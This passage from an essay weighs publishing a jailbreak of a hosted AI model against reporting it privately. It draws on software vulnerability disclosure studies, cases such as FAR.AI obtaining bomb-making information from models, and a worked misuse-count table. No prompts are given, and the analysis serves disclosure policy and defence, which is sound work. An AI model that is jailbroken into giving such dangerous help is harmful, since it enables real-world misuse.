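The threat of publication may also push a company to fix a flaw, even if nobody publishes anything. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora and colleagues, 2008) uses a mathematical model to study how long to give a company before publishing. The length of this period affects how quickly and how well the company patches the flaw, so an organisation such as CERT/CC can use a deadline to influence the company.

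Publication also attracts attackers. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reviews research by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average, so secrecy had not kept the flaws from everyone. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. In a separate study of flaws with public attack code, the median time before that code appeared was two days.

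Software developers now often prepare a fix before a flaw becomes public. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with fixes on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 97.1% of the fixes predated public disclosure, by a median of 18 days. The sample excludes flaws that were never fixed, so it overstates how often fixes come first. Users may wait much longer for a version that includes the fix. In the Apache ecosystem, a large collection of free software, *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 117 days between disclosure and the first release without the flaw. An AI developer that hosts its own model avoids most of this delay.

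### How quickly developers fix jailbreaks

There is no comparable body of data on jailbreaks, only scattered cases so far. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish repair times, but it does not exist yet.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5, the fastest that is well documented, took three weeks and followed a private report and a government order, not publication. A developer can evidently act quickly when it has a lot to lose by delaying, even if nobody has published the jailbreak.

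The BBC's tests show how a repair can fail to last. When its journalists tried the same techniques four months later, most of the models they tested refused. The developers may have made the repairs at any time in between, so four months is only an upper limit on how long the repairs took. Faisal does not establish whether the developers fixed the April techniques because of the BBC. In October, FAR.AI used similar public techniques to get detailed bomb-making information from many models, again including versions of Grok and Gemini.

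Other private reports achieved little. Michael Fire and Lior Rokach, two of the Ben-Gurion University researchers who called for controls on "dark" AI models, contacted leading developers about a universal jailbreak. Futurism reports that they found the response "underwhelming". Some companies did not reply, and others said jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes. Their experience and xAI's automated reply to Barton-Cooper support the complaint that developers neglect private reports, but don't prove that publishing the prompts would have led to faster or more durable repairs.

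A proper test would compare jailbreaks that researchers published with similar ones they reported privately. It would also have to check whether slightly reworded prompts still worked after the repair, because blocking one prompt is a less complete repair than removing a line of faulty code.

### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to reason about publication when the data are this poor. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics argued, by analogy with software flaws, that openness would help defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that the analogy holds only if the knowledge helps defenders more than attackers, which varies between fields.

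Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the same thing independently or learned it from one another. It also helps them less if they still need skills or resources that it does not provide. Publishing a jailbreak therefore helps attackers most when the prompt is hard to discover but easy to use.

Publication can help defenders by giving them a warning or technical details, or by getting more people to work on a solution. These benefits matter only if a good solution exists and can reach the people who need it, as a repair to a hosted AI model can.

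The developer's control over a hosted model weakens the case for publishing a jailbreak. Many programmers can help repair free software, but only the developer can change the safeguards of Claude or Gemini, so a private report reaches everyone who can make the repair. Publishing the prompt speeds up the repair mainly if it pressures a developer that would have delayed, or reaches other developers whose models have the same weakness. A public statement that a jailbreak exists could create some of that pressure, and private reports could reach most of the other developers.

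Outside researchers may still need technical details to invent better defences. Shevlane and Dafoe note that authors can choose how much to publish, from basic insights to easy-to-use tools, and can prepare defensive tools to release at the same time. Someone who finds a jailbreak could give developers enough examples to train a classifier, then publish a general explanation. But information about the defence can also help attackers. Grover's developers found that articles written by their fake news model were harder to detect once they had passed through a detector. A detailed account of a repaired classifier could similarly show attackers what to avoid.

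Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered AI research in general and left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of companies. Their conclusion is a reason to examine each kind of jailbreak rather than assume that publishing any of them favours attackers.

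### A worked example

Suppose a few criminals know a jailbreak for a hosted model and use it twice a day. Suppose also that publishing a guide would raise misuse to ten cases a day, and that a repair would stop it completely.

| What the finder does | When the developer fixes it | Cases before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes immediately | After 5 days | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Reports privately | After 60 days | 60 × 2 = 120 |
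| Reports privately | After 14 days | 14 × 2 = 28 |

Immediate publication leads to less misuse than a private report only if the developer would take more than 25 days to fix the flaw after a private report. Misuse is five times as frequent after publication, and the developer then takes five days to fix the flaw, so publication leads to as much misuse as 25 days without it.

The finder usually can't know in advance how quickly the developer will act, but a deadline limits the harm from guessing wrong. Suppose the finder reports the jailbreak privately and publishes it after 14 days if the developer has done nothing. If the developer responds to the private report, the total is still 28 cases. If the developer acts only after publication, there are 28 cases during the embargo and 50 afterwards, or 78 in total. That is worse than immediate publication but much better than waiting 60 days.

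Publication can increase total misuse even if it leads the developer to repair the flaw sooner. Suppose publication brought a 60-day repair forward by 29 days, the improvement Arora and colleagues estimated for software. The repair would then take 31 days, and at ten cases a day there would be 310 cases, compared with 120 over the 60 days after a private report. At these rates, a 29-day improvement would reduce total misuse only if the private repair would have taken less than about 36 days.

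The answer also depends on how much the guide increases misuse. If most interested criminals already knew the jailbreak, publication might raise misuse from two cases a day to three. Five days would then produce 15 cases, fewer than would occur during even the 14-day private repair. If the guide raised misuse to 100 cases a day, the same five days would produce 500. Counting cases also gives a prank and a poisoning equal weight, but a small increase in the most dangerous kind of misuse could outweigh a large reduction in the rest.

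Publication does more harm when the repair is incomplete. Suppose the developer blocks the published prompt after five days, but readers adapt it and misuse the model once a day. The total would reach 120 cases on day 75, which is the same total as for a slow private report followed by a complete repair. A repair made after a private report may also be incomplete, but fewer people would have a prompt to adapt.

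If no fix exists, publication would add eight cases every day for as long as people used the model. After 60 days there would be 600 cases instead of 120, and after a year 3,650 instead of 730. Public pressure could still help if it persuaded the developer to withdraw the model or remove the dangerous ability, although legitimate users would also lose whatever was withdrawn or removed. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. But if altered copies already answer the same questions, a new guide might leave misuse close to two cases a day.
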